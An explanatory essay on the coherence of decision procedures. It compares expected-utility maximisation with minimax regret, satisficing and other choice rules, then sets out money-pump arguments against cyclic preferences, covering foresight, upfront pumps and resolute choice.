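# Coherence of decision procedures: utility maximisation compared with models of human choice

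## Preferences, choices and what it means to be consistent

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. An agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. A *decision procedure* is a rule that takes a set of available options, called the *menu*, and returns a choice. "Take the option that pays the most on average" is a decision procedure, and so is "take whatever I took last time". A *gamble* is an option whose outcome depends on chance, with stated probabilities, such as a raffle ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of winning a bicycle.

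Some decision procedures produce choices that are inconsistent with each other. For example, a diner might pick fish over salad, salad over soup and soup over fish. Each choice is unremarkable, but no single ranking of the dishes can account for all three. Decision theorists want to know which procedures lead to such inconsistency and whether the inconsistency matters.

A normative theory of choice is about how people should choose, while a descriptive theory (economists often write "positive") is about how they do choose. The two are easy to confuse because they share almost all their vocabulary and often the same equations, but evidence bears on them differently. If people in an experiment choose in a circle, that is evidence against a descriptive theory that rules out circles, but the normative theory may still be right. As the philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences,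 and Utility Theory*, people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody concludes that the rules of arithmetic are wrong.

### Three gambles

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, gave 200 people a series of choices between two gambles at a time, with one set of questions for a random half of them and a different set for the other half. Each person first picked a sealed envelope from a box of 100, which held tickets numbered 1 to 100, one to an envelope. After answering twenty questions the person rolled a twenty-sided die to select one of them, opened the envelope, and received whatever the chosen gamble paid on that ticket. Three of the gambles, which only the 100 people in the first half faced, are small enough to work out by hand:

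| Gamble | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Expected value | Expected utility (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 | £5.40 | 1.27 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 | £4.80 | 1.70 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4.00 | 2.00 |

A is the long shot, and B has a smaller prize but twice A's chance of winning. C pays £4 for certain, which still counts as a gamble with a single outcome of probability 1.

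The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For A that is 0.3 × £18 = £5.40, for B it is 0.6 × £8 = £4.80, and for C it is £4. Someone who always chooses the highest expected value therefore ranks them A, B, C.

But an extra pound may matter less to a person who is already getting several. *Expected utility* accounts for this by replacing each sum of money with a number, its utility, and averaging the utilities instead of the pounds. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, so that £4 has utility 2 and £16 has utility 4. Then the expected utility of A is 0.3 × √18, or about 1.27, that of B is 0.6 × √8, or about 1.70, and that of C is 2. The order is now C, B, A, the reverse of the order by average money. To a chooser with this utility function, A is worth the same as a certain £1.62 and B the same as a certain £2.88.

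### The procedure, the preferences and the utility function

Suppose an observer sees someone choose C over B, B over A, and C over A. The person may have used square roots, or may have taken the gamble most likely to pay something. The second rule needs no multiplication, and it gives the same three choices because C has 100 winning tickets, B has 60 and A has 30.

The procedure, the revealed preferences and the utility function are three different things. The procedure is whatever the person does to arrive at a choice. The revealed preferences are the pattern in those choices, which here is C over B over A. The utility function is a set of numbers that the observer writes down to describe the pattern. The numbers 2.00, 1.70 and 1.27 describe it, and so do 3, 2 and 1.

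Economists say that an agent chooses "as if" maximising utility when an observer can give every option a number such that the agent always takes the option with the highest one, whatever procedure the agent actually uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says more carefully that the preferences "can be represented as maximising utility". Hausman imagines a shopper called Jill who writes foods on lined paper, with better-liked foods on higher lines and equally liked foods on the same line. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function for Jill. The numbers only record which line each food is on, so a banana's higher utility does not explain why Jill takes it over an apple.

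According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and thought that a person preferred whatever gave more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Economists then started from preferences instead and used utility to represent them. They kept the old word, so "people maximise utility" is still easily mistaken for a claim about what people are after.

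An "as if" description is also only as good as the choices it is based on. Suppose a fourth gamble pays £100 on 99 of the tickets and nothing on the last. The square-root chooser prefers it to C (0.99 × 10 = 9.9, against 2 for C), but the person who wants the best chance of winning something still takes C, which pays on all 100 tickets. The two procedures agree on the first three gambles, so an observer who has seen only those choices can't predict whether someone will pick the fourth gamble or C.

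Theorists still disagree about whether preferences are anything more than patterns in choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Hausman thinks this cannot work, and gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison when he could still have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. He clearly didn't; he falsely believed that eloping was no longer possible. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists. She argues that even theorists who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should interpret the preferences in their models as choice behaviour. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the right interpretation depends on the purpose.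 Treating utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real is better for describing people, but normative work needs the interpretation on which they merely represent preferences.

An experimenter checking whether choices are consistent can hardly avoid the behavioural reading, since choices are what can be recorded. But as Romeo's case shows, an experimenter who doesn't know what the chooser believes about the options can easily mistake a misunderstanding for a preference.

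### The conditions for consistency

Theorists usually start with one relation, "at least as preferred as", and use it to define the others. An agent *prefers* A to B if A is at least as preferred as B but not vice versa, like someone who always takes tea over coffee. An agent is *indifferent* between A and B if each is at least as preferred as the other, like a shopper facing two identical tins of soup.

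*Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A child who can rank any two flavours in an ice-cream shop has complete preferences over the flavours. Completeness is much less convincing as a requirement of rationality when the options have little in common, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. On the behavioural reading, completeness is almost automatic, because a person facing a menu always ends up doing something. But Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a way to look for failures of it. If someone prefers neither an apple nor an orange to the other, the test is to bruise the apple slightly. A person who was indifferent will now prefer the orange. A person who still has no preference has a *preferential gap* between the two fruits.

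*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. Someone who likes cherries better than blueberries and blueberries better than strawberries should like cherries better than strawberries. The most blatant violation is a *preference cycle*, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who wants to cut down on sugar and can't taste a difference of one lump, so prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three to one.

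Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of that kind. If 1,000 cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Nothing is wrong with any single comparison, but the drinker's indifference is not transitive.

Two further conditions apply to gambles in particular. *Independence* means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who would rather have a week in Cardiff than a week in Bangkok should also prefer a raffle with Cardiff as first prize to a raffle with Bangkok as first prize, provided the odds and all the other prizes are the same. Or take the three gambles and toss a coin first, paying nothing on tails. A becomes £18 with probability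 0.15, B becomes £8 with probability 0.3, and C becomes £4 with probability 0.5. An agent who ranked the originals C, B, A has to rank the diluted versions in the same order. (Loomes and colleagues put exactly these diluted versions to the same 100 people.)

*Continuity* means that if A is the worst of three options, C the best and B in between, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For the square-root chooser, a certain £4 is as good as £18 on about 47 tickets out of 100 and nothing on the rest. People tend to resist this condition when the worst outcome is terrible, and many would say that no chance of dying is worth $10. Yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance that a car kills them.

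*Contraction consistency* requires that an option the agent chooses from a large menu still be chosen when other options are removed. A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, salad and soup should still pick fish when the soup runs out. Philosophers agree less about this condition. *Rational choice*, a paper on means and ends, defends someone who will take an apple when bananas and cherries are also available, but not when the cherries are gone. By its definition, a person can violate contraction consistency without being irrational, because choices are irrational only if some sequence of decisions could lead the chooser to an outcome they would have rejected when choosing directly among all the options available at the start.

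All of these conditions depend on what counts as the same option. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. When a large slice is added, the guest takes the medium one. These choices breach contraction consistency only if the medium slice counts as the same option in both cases. To a polite person it does not, because in the first case it is the largest slice on the plate.

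Redescribing the options this way seems fair for cake, but it can remove any inconsistency. If Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, a friend can always say that "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are two different options, and the cycle disappears. Hausman takes his remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts nearly the same rule. The rule blocks the trick, but someone now has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the axioms don't determine that. For the three gambles, someone has to decide whether £8 on ticket 12 is the same outcome when the rejected gamble would have paid £4 as when it would have paid £18.

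### What consistency leaves open

The conditions govern how preferences fit together and place very few limits on what those preferences are. Hausman describes a man, Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots. Peter violates no condition unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Some philosophers find the conditions far too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to anything that will happen on a future Tuesday, which seems irrational even if it is consistent with everything else the person wants.

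Consistency also allows different orders of the gambles. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A are both complete and transitive, and because both come from expected-utility calculations (the first with utility equal to the amount of money), they also satisfy independence and continuity. Consistency alone can't show which is right. As Loomes and colleagues note, someone who maximises expected utility could have any of the six possible orders. Even the odd-looking A, C, B would suit a person who needs £18 for the train home and has little use for smaller sums. If £0, £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 0, 1, 1.2 and 5, the expected utility is 1.5 for A, 1 for C and 0.72 for B.

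Of the 100 people who faced these three gambles, six chose in the order A, B, C and 42 in the order C, B, A. Another 18 chose in a cycle, which no ranking can describe. Each of the 42 gave up £1.40 on average by choosing C over A, but that choice violates none of the conditions.

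## Choosing the option with the highest score

Unless they made mistakes or some gambles tied, the 18 people who chose in a cycle can't have scored each gamble independently and chosen the one with the highest score. Expected value and expected utility both work that way, and so does the usual form of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gambles. These procedures calculate scores in very different ways, but they all produce consistent choices, even if the scores are absurd.

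### Why fixed scores rule out cycles

If a procedure gives each option A a number u(A) that stays the same whatever else is on the menu, its preferences are complete, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C), then u(A) ≥ u(C), so the preferences are also transitive. If u(A) is the highest number on a menu, it is still the highest after some of the other options disappear, so the choices are contraction-consistent. A preference cycle is impossible because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

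The proof holds wherever the scores come from. A shopper who scores wines by the weight of the bottle will never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines someone so afraid of odd numbers that they prefer $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1. These choices are rational in the technical sense that economists use, though, as Border says, most sane people would disagree. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who always picks whatever makes them least happy. An observer can still describe this person as maximising a ranking, which is the happiness ranking in reverse.

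### From choices back to a ranking

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent's procedure, but knows which options the agent would accept from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of options. The agent accepts at least one option from each menu and may accept several, like the shopper with two identical tins of soup.

Amartya Sen called contraction consistency *property alpha*. His *property beta*, or *expansion consistency*, requires that if two options are both acceptable on a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still acceptable or neither is. If judges split a prize between two novels and then add five more to the shortlist, they can keep both winners or drop both, but not keep only one.

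Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen showed that an observer can describe any agent who meets both conditions as maximising a ranking. In this ranking, X is at least as high as Y if the agent would accept X when they are the only options. The ranking is complete because the agent accepts something from every pair.

To show that it is transitive, suppose that X is acceptable against Y, and Y against Z, and consider a menu of all three. If Z is acceptable on that menu, then by alpha Z is acceptable against Y alone. Y is also acceptable against Z, so by beta Y is acceptable among the three. The same reasoning applied to X and Y shows that if Y is acceptable among the three, X is too. So whichever option is acceptable among the three, X is also acceptable, and by alpha X is acceptable against Z.

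Similar steps show that the agent accepts exactly the highest-ranked options on every menu. An option's score can then be the number of options that rank no higher than it does.

Beta matters because alpha alone allows preferential gaps. For example, a person may have no preference between an orange and a slightly bruised apple, and find either acceptable when those are the only two fruits. If a sound apple is added, the person would take the sound apple or the orange but never the bruised apple. These choices satisfy alpha but violate beta, and no set of scores can describe them. If an agent chooses exactly one option from every menu, beta holds automatically, and alpha is then enough by itself, as Rubinstein and Salant note.

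The theorem needs a lot of data, though. Suppose a person chooses gamble A over B, B over C and C over A. If an experimenter offers only pairs, contraction consistency doesn't apply, because no menu contains another. If the experimenter also offers all three gambles on one menu, the person has to violate the condition, because whichever gamble they choose, they would choose one of the others over it in a pair. Border points out that social scientists never have observations as complete as many of these theorems assume.

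### When the score depends on the menu

Suppose a farmer has to pick a crop without knowing whether the summer will be dry or wet, and has no idea of the probabilities. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for such cases, *minimax regret*. An option's regret in a state of the world is the gap between what it pays there and the most that any option on the menu would have paid. The farmer finds each crop's largest regret and plants the crop for which it is smallest. (Regret theory, a later model of how people choose, uses a related idea.)

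Here are the profits from three crops, in thousands of pounds:

| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer | Largest regret, a and b only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| c | −5 | 13 | – | 11 |

With only a and b on the menu, the best possible profits are 6 in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one. Crop a falls short of the best profit by 6 in a dry summer, and b falls short by 5 in a wet one. The largest regret is therefore smaller for b, so the farmer plants b. Adding crop c raises the best wet-summer profit to 13. Crop b now falls short by 8 in a wet summer, while a's largest regret is still 6, in a dry summer. The farmer switches from b to a, even though c is not the crop the farmer plants in either case.

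A joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser has the same structure. He ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned there was also cherry.

Within any one menu, the farmer ranks the crops by a single number, their largest regret, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Inconsistencies appear only between menus, and choices from pairs can even form a cycle. Suppose crops A, B and C pay (0, 4, 6), (4, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 4) in three kinds of summer. Between A and B, the largest regrets are 4 and 6, so the farmer chooses A. By the same arithmetic, the farmer chooses B over C and C over A.

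As Rubinstein and Salant point out, a person who breaks contraction consistency may also choose differently when one decision is split into two. For example, a farmer who sees all three seed catalogues together plants a. If a merchant offers c first and the farmer turns it down and forgets it, the farmer then compares only a and b, and plants b.

### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

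Minimax regret has several alternatives, each with its own defect. *Maximin* selects the option with the best worst case. Leonid Hurwicz's rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this rule to a three-page note from February 1951. *Equal weighting* treats all states as equally likely and selects the option with the highest average.

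The mathematician John Milnor compared these rules with minimax regret. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, tested them against a list of axioms, and the published version came out in 1954. All four rules satisfy six of his ten axioms. They rank every option on a menu, for instance, and they rank one option above another that does worse in every state. The other four axioms separate them:

| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal weighting |
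|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option leaves the order of the old ones unchanged | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus in one state, whatever the choice, leaves the order unchanged | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a state twice leaves the order unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tossing a coin between two equally ranked options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin can reverse its ranking when every option gets the same bonus in one state. It ranks b above a because b's worst profit is 5 and a's is 0. But if the government promises every farmer 10 in a dry summer, the profits become (10, 10) for a and (16, 5) for b, and maximin ranks a above b. It is odd to change crops because of a subsidy that farmers receive whichever crop they plant.

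With equal weighting, the ranking of options can depend on how someone lists the states. Take the three gambles from the envelope experiment and suppose the person doesn't know how many tickets fall in each column. Averaged over the three columns, A pays £6, B about £5.33 and C £4. If the person splits the last column into four, making six columns, the averages become £3, about £2.67 and £4. C moves from last to first even though the gambles are the same. Expected utility avoids this because splitting a state also splits its probability.

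Hurwicz's rule fails on the coin toss unless it puts all the weight on the worst case. Suppose one option pays 10 in the first of three states, another pays 10 in the second, and both pay nothing otherwise, so their scores are equal. A coin toss between them is worth 5 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third. Its worst case is the same as theirs but its best case is half as good, so it scores half as much as either option.

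In a review of *Decision Processes*, the collection that included Milnor's paper, Suppes (1955) noted that none of the four rules has all the listed properties, and that Milnor characterised each rule by some of them. So a person without probabilities who insists on contraction consistency has to give up another property that looks reasonable.

Minimax regret does limit which new options can change the ranking of existing ones. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, use a weaker condition that it satisfies: adding an option leaves the existing ranking unchanged if in every state some existing option does at least as well as the new one. Adding a crop that pays (−5, 10) would therefore not have changed the farmer's ranking. Puppe and Schlag also found that Milnor's axioms don't always determine a single rule. If every profit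 a firm can make in a recession is lower than every profit it can make in a boom, the firm could ignore the recession and still satisfy all the axioms for maximin.

Meeting more of the axioms doesn't necessarily make a rule better. Hurwicz proved that a few mild-looking conditions force a person to ignore everything between the best and worst cases. Two of these conditions are that the order of the states doesn't matter, and that merging two states makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them. Merging the last two states of (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) gives (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in order, so the person must be indifferent, even though the first option is good in two states out of three and the second in only one. Any option (0, x, 10), with x between 0 and 10, lies between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10), which the person ranks equally, so x makes no difference.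 By this reasoning, a crop that fails in one of a hundred listed states is no better than a crop that fails in 99 of them. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* treats this as a case of axioms that look harmless separately but cause problems together.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

The rules so far require a person to examine every option. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described people who instead go through the options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. The order of the search determines whether their choices look any different from those of a person who maximises.

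Suppose a person always considers gambles A, B and C in that order and takes the first that is good enough, meaning it has at least an even chance of paying something. A has only 30 winning tickets, so the person passes over it and takes B. If B scores 3, C scores 2 and A scores 1, this person picks the highest-scoring option on every menu. In general, good-enough options score above all the others, and the earlier ones score higher. Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person who finds nothing good enough takes the last option, so among options that aren't good enough, the later ones score higher. The order and the threshold never change, so the scores don't either, and the proof about fixed scores applies.

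If the order varies, the description fails. The person who took B from the full list may take C the next day if A is gone and C is printed above B. That breaks contraction consistency. A person with lower standards can even choose in a cycle. If they accept any gamble that might pay £4, all three qualify, and they take whichever comes first. When the pairs are listed as A and B, then B and C, then C and A, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

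A threshold that depends on the available options causes the same problem. A tenant might take the first flat that costs less than the average price of those on offer. Given flats at £900 and £800, in that order, the tenant takes the one at £800. Adding a third at £1,300 raises the average from £850 to £1,000, so the tenant takes the one at £900.

Rubinstein and Salant show that even choices made under a changing order can look consistent if an observer counts an option as acceptable whenever the person would take it under some order. All the good-enough options then tie for the highest score, and both of Sen's conditions hold. But Rubinstein and Salant object that this method discards useful information. Shop and restaurant owners often know the order in which customers saw the options, and that order predicts which of the tied options customers will take.

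They also give an example of a systematic procedure that breaks contraction consistency. A traveller crosses off any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then picks a favourite from the rest. Suppose the traveller prefers the Castle to the Abbey and the Abbey to the Bridge, but the Bridge has more stars than the Castle and a lower price. With all three on the list, the traveller crosses off the Castle and takes the Abbey, but if the Bridge is removed, the traveller takes the Castle. No ranking fits these choices, but an observer who knows the two steps can work out from the choices which hotels the traveller crosses off and how the traveller ranks the rest.

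### Describing the options more finely

Some menu-dependent choices seem sensible. Sen's polite guest, who avoids the largest slice of cake, would also leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take an apple if there were two. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host from the offer. Sen also discusses options that matter because people can refuse them. A hunger striker who refuses a good meal makes a stronger point than one who has only a crust to refuse.

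Defenders of alpha and beta can reply that the conditions apply only to changes of menu that carry no information about how desirable the options are. This would answer the tea example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* raises the worry that these changes cannot be identified without relying on conditions of the same kind as alpha and beta, which would make the defence circular.

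Broome's approach of describing outcomes more finely also covers the apple and the hunger strike. But as with Jack's cycle, redescription without limits would excuse anybody, including the farmer. If "b when c is available" and "b when c is not" are different options, and every other option is also distinguished by its menu, then no option appears on two menus and no choice can violate contraction consistency.

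In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gives his version of Broome's limit, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which says that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He applies it to a person who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing the mountain would be cowardly. The person's preferences are consistent, though they look cyclic, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home with a clear conscience.

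Even with the principle, the person's preferences can still form a cycle. A rational person may care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. So "home, when the only alternative is Rome" is the same outcome as "home, without being a coward". If the person also prefers mountaineering to that outcome, the cycle returns. Someone could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, so the person can't dismiss this preference as being about an impossible choice. Without the principle, the person could reply that nobody will ever face a choice between mountaineering and "home, when the only alternative is Rome".

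A technical objection concerns a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste alike, one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same outcome as three. One lump should then be the same outcome as three, but the drinker can taste the difference between them. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

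The case against the farmer depends on whether it is rational to care that a profit of 5 came in a summer when another crop would have made 13. Gustafsson argues, about a similar case, that a rational person who has paid for something should not mind the further fact that they could have kept it for free. If he is right, and the same applies to crops, the farmer's switch from b to a is a real inconsistency. The switch is easier to defend if the farmer loses sleep over missed profits, since it is reasonable to want to avoid that.

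## How a money pump works, and when an agent can avoid it

No ranking fits a preference cycle. Many philosophers think it is worse that a clever dealer can take money from anyone who has such a cycle. A *money pump* is a series of offers in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

Suppose an agent prefers gamble B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each preference can seem reasonable. B has twice A's chance of winning, C guarantees £4, and A's £18 prize may look worth the risk when the alternative is only £4. The agent owns A, and its outcome is not yet known. A dealer offers to swap B for A, then C for B, and the agent accepts both trades. Finally, the dealer offers to take back C in exchange for A if the agent also pays a penny. If the agent's preference for A over C is worth more than a penny, it pays. The agent now has A again but a penny less, and the dealer can repeat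 the trades.

The idea goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers the lowest rank to the highest, because the prestige does not outweigh $1,000. The department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to become a full professor, then points out that he would rather be an assistant professor. The paper uses the story mainly as an illustration. Its own argument is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever one he takes, he prefers another.

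### Looking ahead

The agent in the standard pump is *short-sighted* (philosophers say "myopic") because it treats each offer as if it were the last. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees what is coming can refuse. In a fair test, the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality.

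An agent with *foresight* predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now. It uses backward induction, which means working backwards from the last offer. If it held C at that point, it would pay the penny for A. Accepting C at the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus a penny, and it prefers B to that, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between A and B, and the agent takes B and keeps it, having paid nothing.

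An agent that makes a plan without predicting its own later choices can still be pumped. A *naive* agent picks a plan at the start but doesn't ask whether it will stick to it. It might aim for C and accept the first two offers. When the dealer then offers A for a penny, the agent can no longer keep A for free, and it pays the penny.

Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that an agent can be money-pumped even if it foresees the later offers. For some years, most philosophers who discussed the subject had thought that foresight protected the agent. In his example, the dealer repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it is holding. If it has accepted B at the start, then accepting C next leads to A minus a penny, while refusing leads the dealer to offer C again, which the agent would accept. It prefers A minus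 a penny to C, so it accepts C the first time. If it refuses B at the start, similar reasoning shows that it will end up with C. It therefore accepts all three offers and pays the penny.

A weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Refusing the first offer is supposed to be irrational, so an agent that had just refused it might well doubt that its next choice would be rational.

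Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solved this by moving the payment to the beginning. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a penny to end the offers | It has A minus a penny | It gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for C | It has C, and the offers end | It gets offer 3 |
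| 3. Swap A for B | It has B, and the offers end | It keeps A for free |

At the third offer the agent would take B, since it prefers B to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and the agent would take C. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a penny and C. The agent prefers A minus a penny, so it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

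In this pump, an agent using foresight would end the series at whichever offer it faced, so it needs much less trust in its future rationality. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first two offers. It would then reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally, and take B. But it prefers C, which it could have had by accepting the second offer, so refusing that offer was irrational. An agent that rationally refused the first offer would therefore take C at the second. But it would rather have paid the penny, so refusing the first offer was irrational too. The argument only requires the agent to stay rational, and to expect to do so, as long as it has made no irrational choice.

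The same design works for cycles of any length. It also works for large sums, provided that a difference of one cent never reverses a preference in the cycle. The dealer first asks for $1,000,000.02 to leave the agent with A. Each later offer costs a cent less, and the offers rotate through C, B and A until the last one, which is B for a single cent. Reasoning backwards from that last offer, the agent pays over a million dollars to keep a gamble that can't pay more than £18. To do this, it has to think through about 100 million offers in advance.

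Tom Dougherty designed a pump that needs no predictions. The agent starts with one of each gamble, and the dealer offers to swap B for its A, C for its B, and A for its C plus a penny. The agent prefers to accept each offer whatever it does about the other two, and it ends up with the same three gambles and a penny less. But this depends on the agent wanting a second B as much as the first, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out, and with gambles that is often untrue.

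The upfront pump is less well known than Schick's objection. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson, 2024) explains it again in about a page, and cites books from 2020 and 2022 in which philosophers still relied on foresight.

### What the argument assumes

Showing that cyclic preferences are irrational takes several premises in addition to the pump itself, and Gustafsson sets them out in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free. The second is that an agent that prefers A to C would give up at least a little to get A. The third is that only what an agent can still reach matters to its choice. The fourth is that the mere possibility of a pump is enough to show that the preferences are irrational.

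An agent that never pays for anything could escape the pump by denying that its preferences have a margin. Gustafsson answers that the pump doesn't need money, because the dealer can ask for anything the agent would rather not lose, such as a minute of its time. If the agent cares only about whole coins, and its preference for A is too weak to be worth one, the dealer can ask for a small chance of a coin. The agent then loses a coin only some of the time, but the dealer still risks nothing.

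Other critics argue that it makes sense for the agent to pay. They say that at the first offer of the upfront pump, the agent can't choose to keep A for free, because it can't make its later self refuse C and B. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible for an agent with these preferences. But he blames the preferences, because their circularity is the only reason the agent can't rely on itself to keep A.

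Rabinowicz discovered the first pump that works against an agent with foresight, but he doubts that such pumps prove cyclic preferences irrational. He accepts that a dealer can exploit an agent with these preferences, and compares the agent with someone whose present beliefs don't match what they expect to believe later. A persistent bookmaker can exploit that person in much the same way, and Rabinowicz doesn't think this settles whether the person is irrational. In his view, if cyclic preferences are irrational, philosophers have to show it by other means. He and Gustafsson left the question open when they published the upfront pump.

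It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is being pumped. A blog post called *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays a dollar to move from one city to another, another dollar to move back, and so on a thousand times. The person may value the journeys, in which case this is not a pump, even though it looks like one. Likewise, an agent that enjoys swapping envelopes is paying for entertainment. Gustafsson can accept both examples because he requires the description of each outcome to include everything the agent cares about, but this means the dealer has to know what those things are.

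Richard Pettigrew objects that people may think they are unlikely to meet such a dealer. Gustafsson replies that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether an agent is rational can't depend on whom it happens to meet. Someone else suggested that competition between dealers would drive down the price, and Gustafsson answers that the victims would still lose money. But Gustafsson doesn't claim that cycles are likely to have bad effects, or that avoiding them is useful. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect real losses, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks that being rational just means doing well in the situations one actually faces.

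### Sticking to a plan

The premise that only reachable options matter has attracted the most criticism. It implies that when the agent gets the third offer in the upfront pump, it should compare A with B and ignore what it refused earlier and what it planned to do.

A *resolute* agent, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, adopts a plan and follows it even where it would have chosen differently without one. In the upfront pump, it can plan to refuse every offer and keep A for free. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly argues that an agent that can look at the whole series of offers has an obvious way out, and that Gustafsson seems to assume the agent has no memory. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the premise on other grounds, claiming that agents succeed in some decision problems only if they consider branches they can no longer reach.

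The agent may remember everything. The premise is only that these memories give it no reason to choose differently, so the complaint about memory isn't quite right. A defender of resolute choice has to explain how the agent manages to refuse the third offer, when it holds A, can have B at no cost, and prefers B. Gustafsson examines six explanations.

The agent might act against its own preference. But its preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about, so it would be choosing something it likes less, all things considered. David Gauthier argued that this can still make sense, because following the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. Gustafsson grants that this is a good reason to adopt the plan. By the third offer, though, an agent that abandons the plan gets B rather than losing a penny.

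Or adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers A to B. The agent would then avoid the pump, but only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson thinks it should do anyway. Alternatively, the agent might become unable to break its plan, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Binding itself would be an extra option that the dealer's offers don't include, and even if it were available, it might cost more than the agent was willing to pay.

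The agent might also care about keeping to its plans, or about not being a money pump. Some philosophers treat this as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks it belongs with everything else the agent cares about. "B, having broken my plan" is then a worse outcome than plain B, and the dispute is about the limits on redescribing outcomes. He argues that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have gone. On his view, an agent that worries about its earlier plan at the third offer is like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

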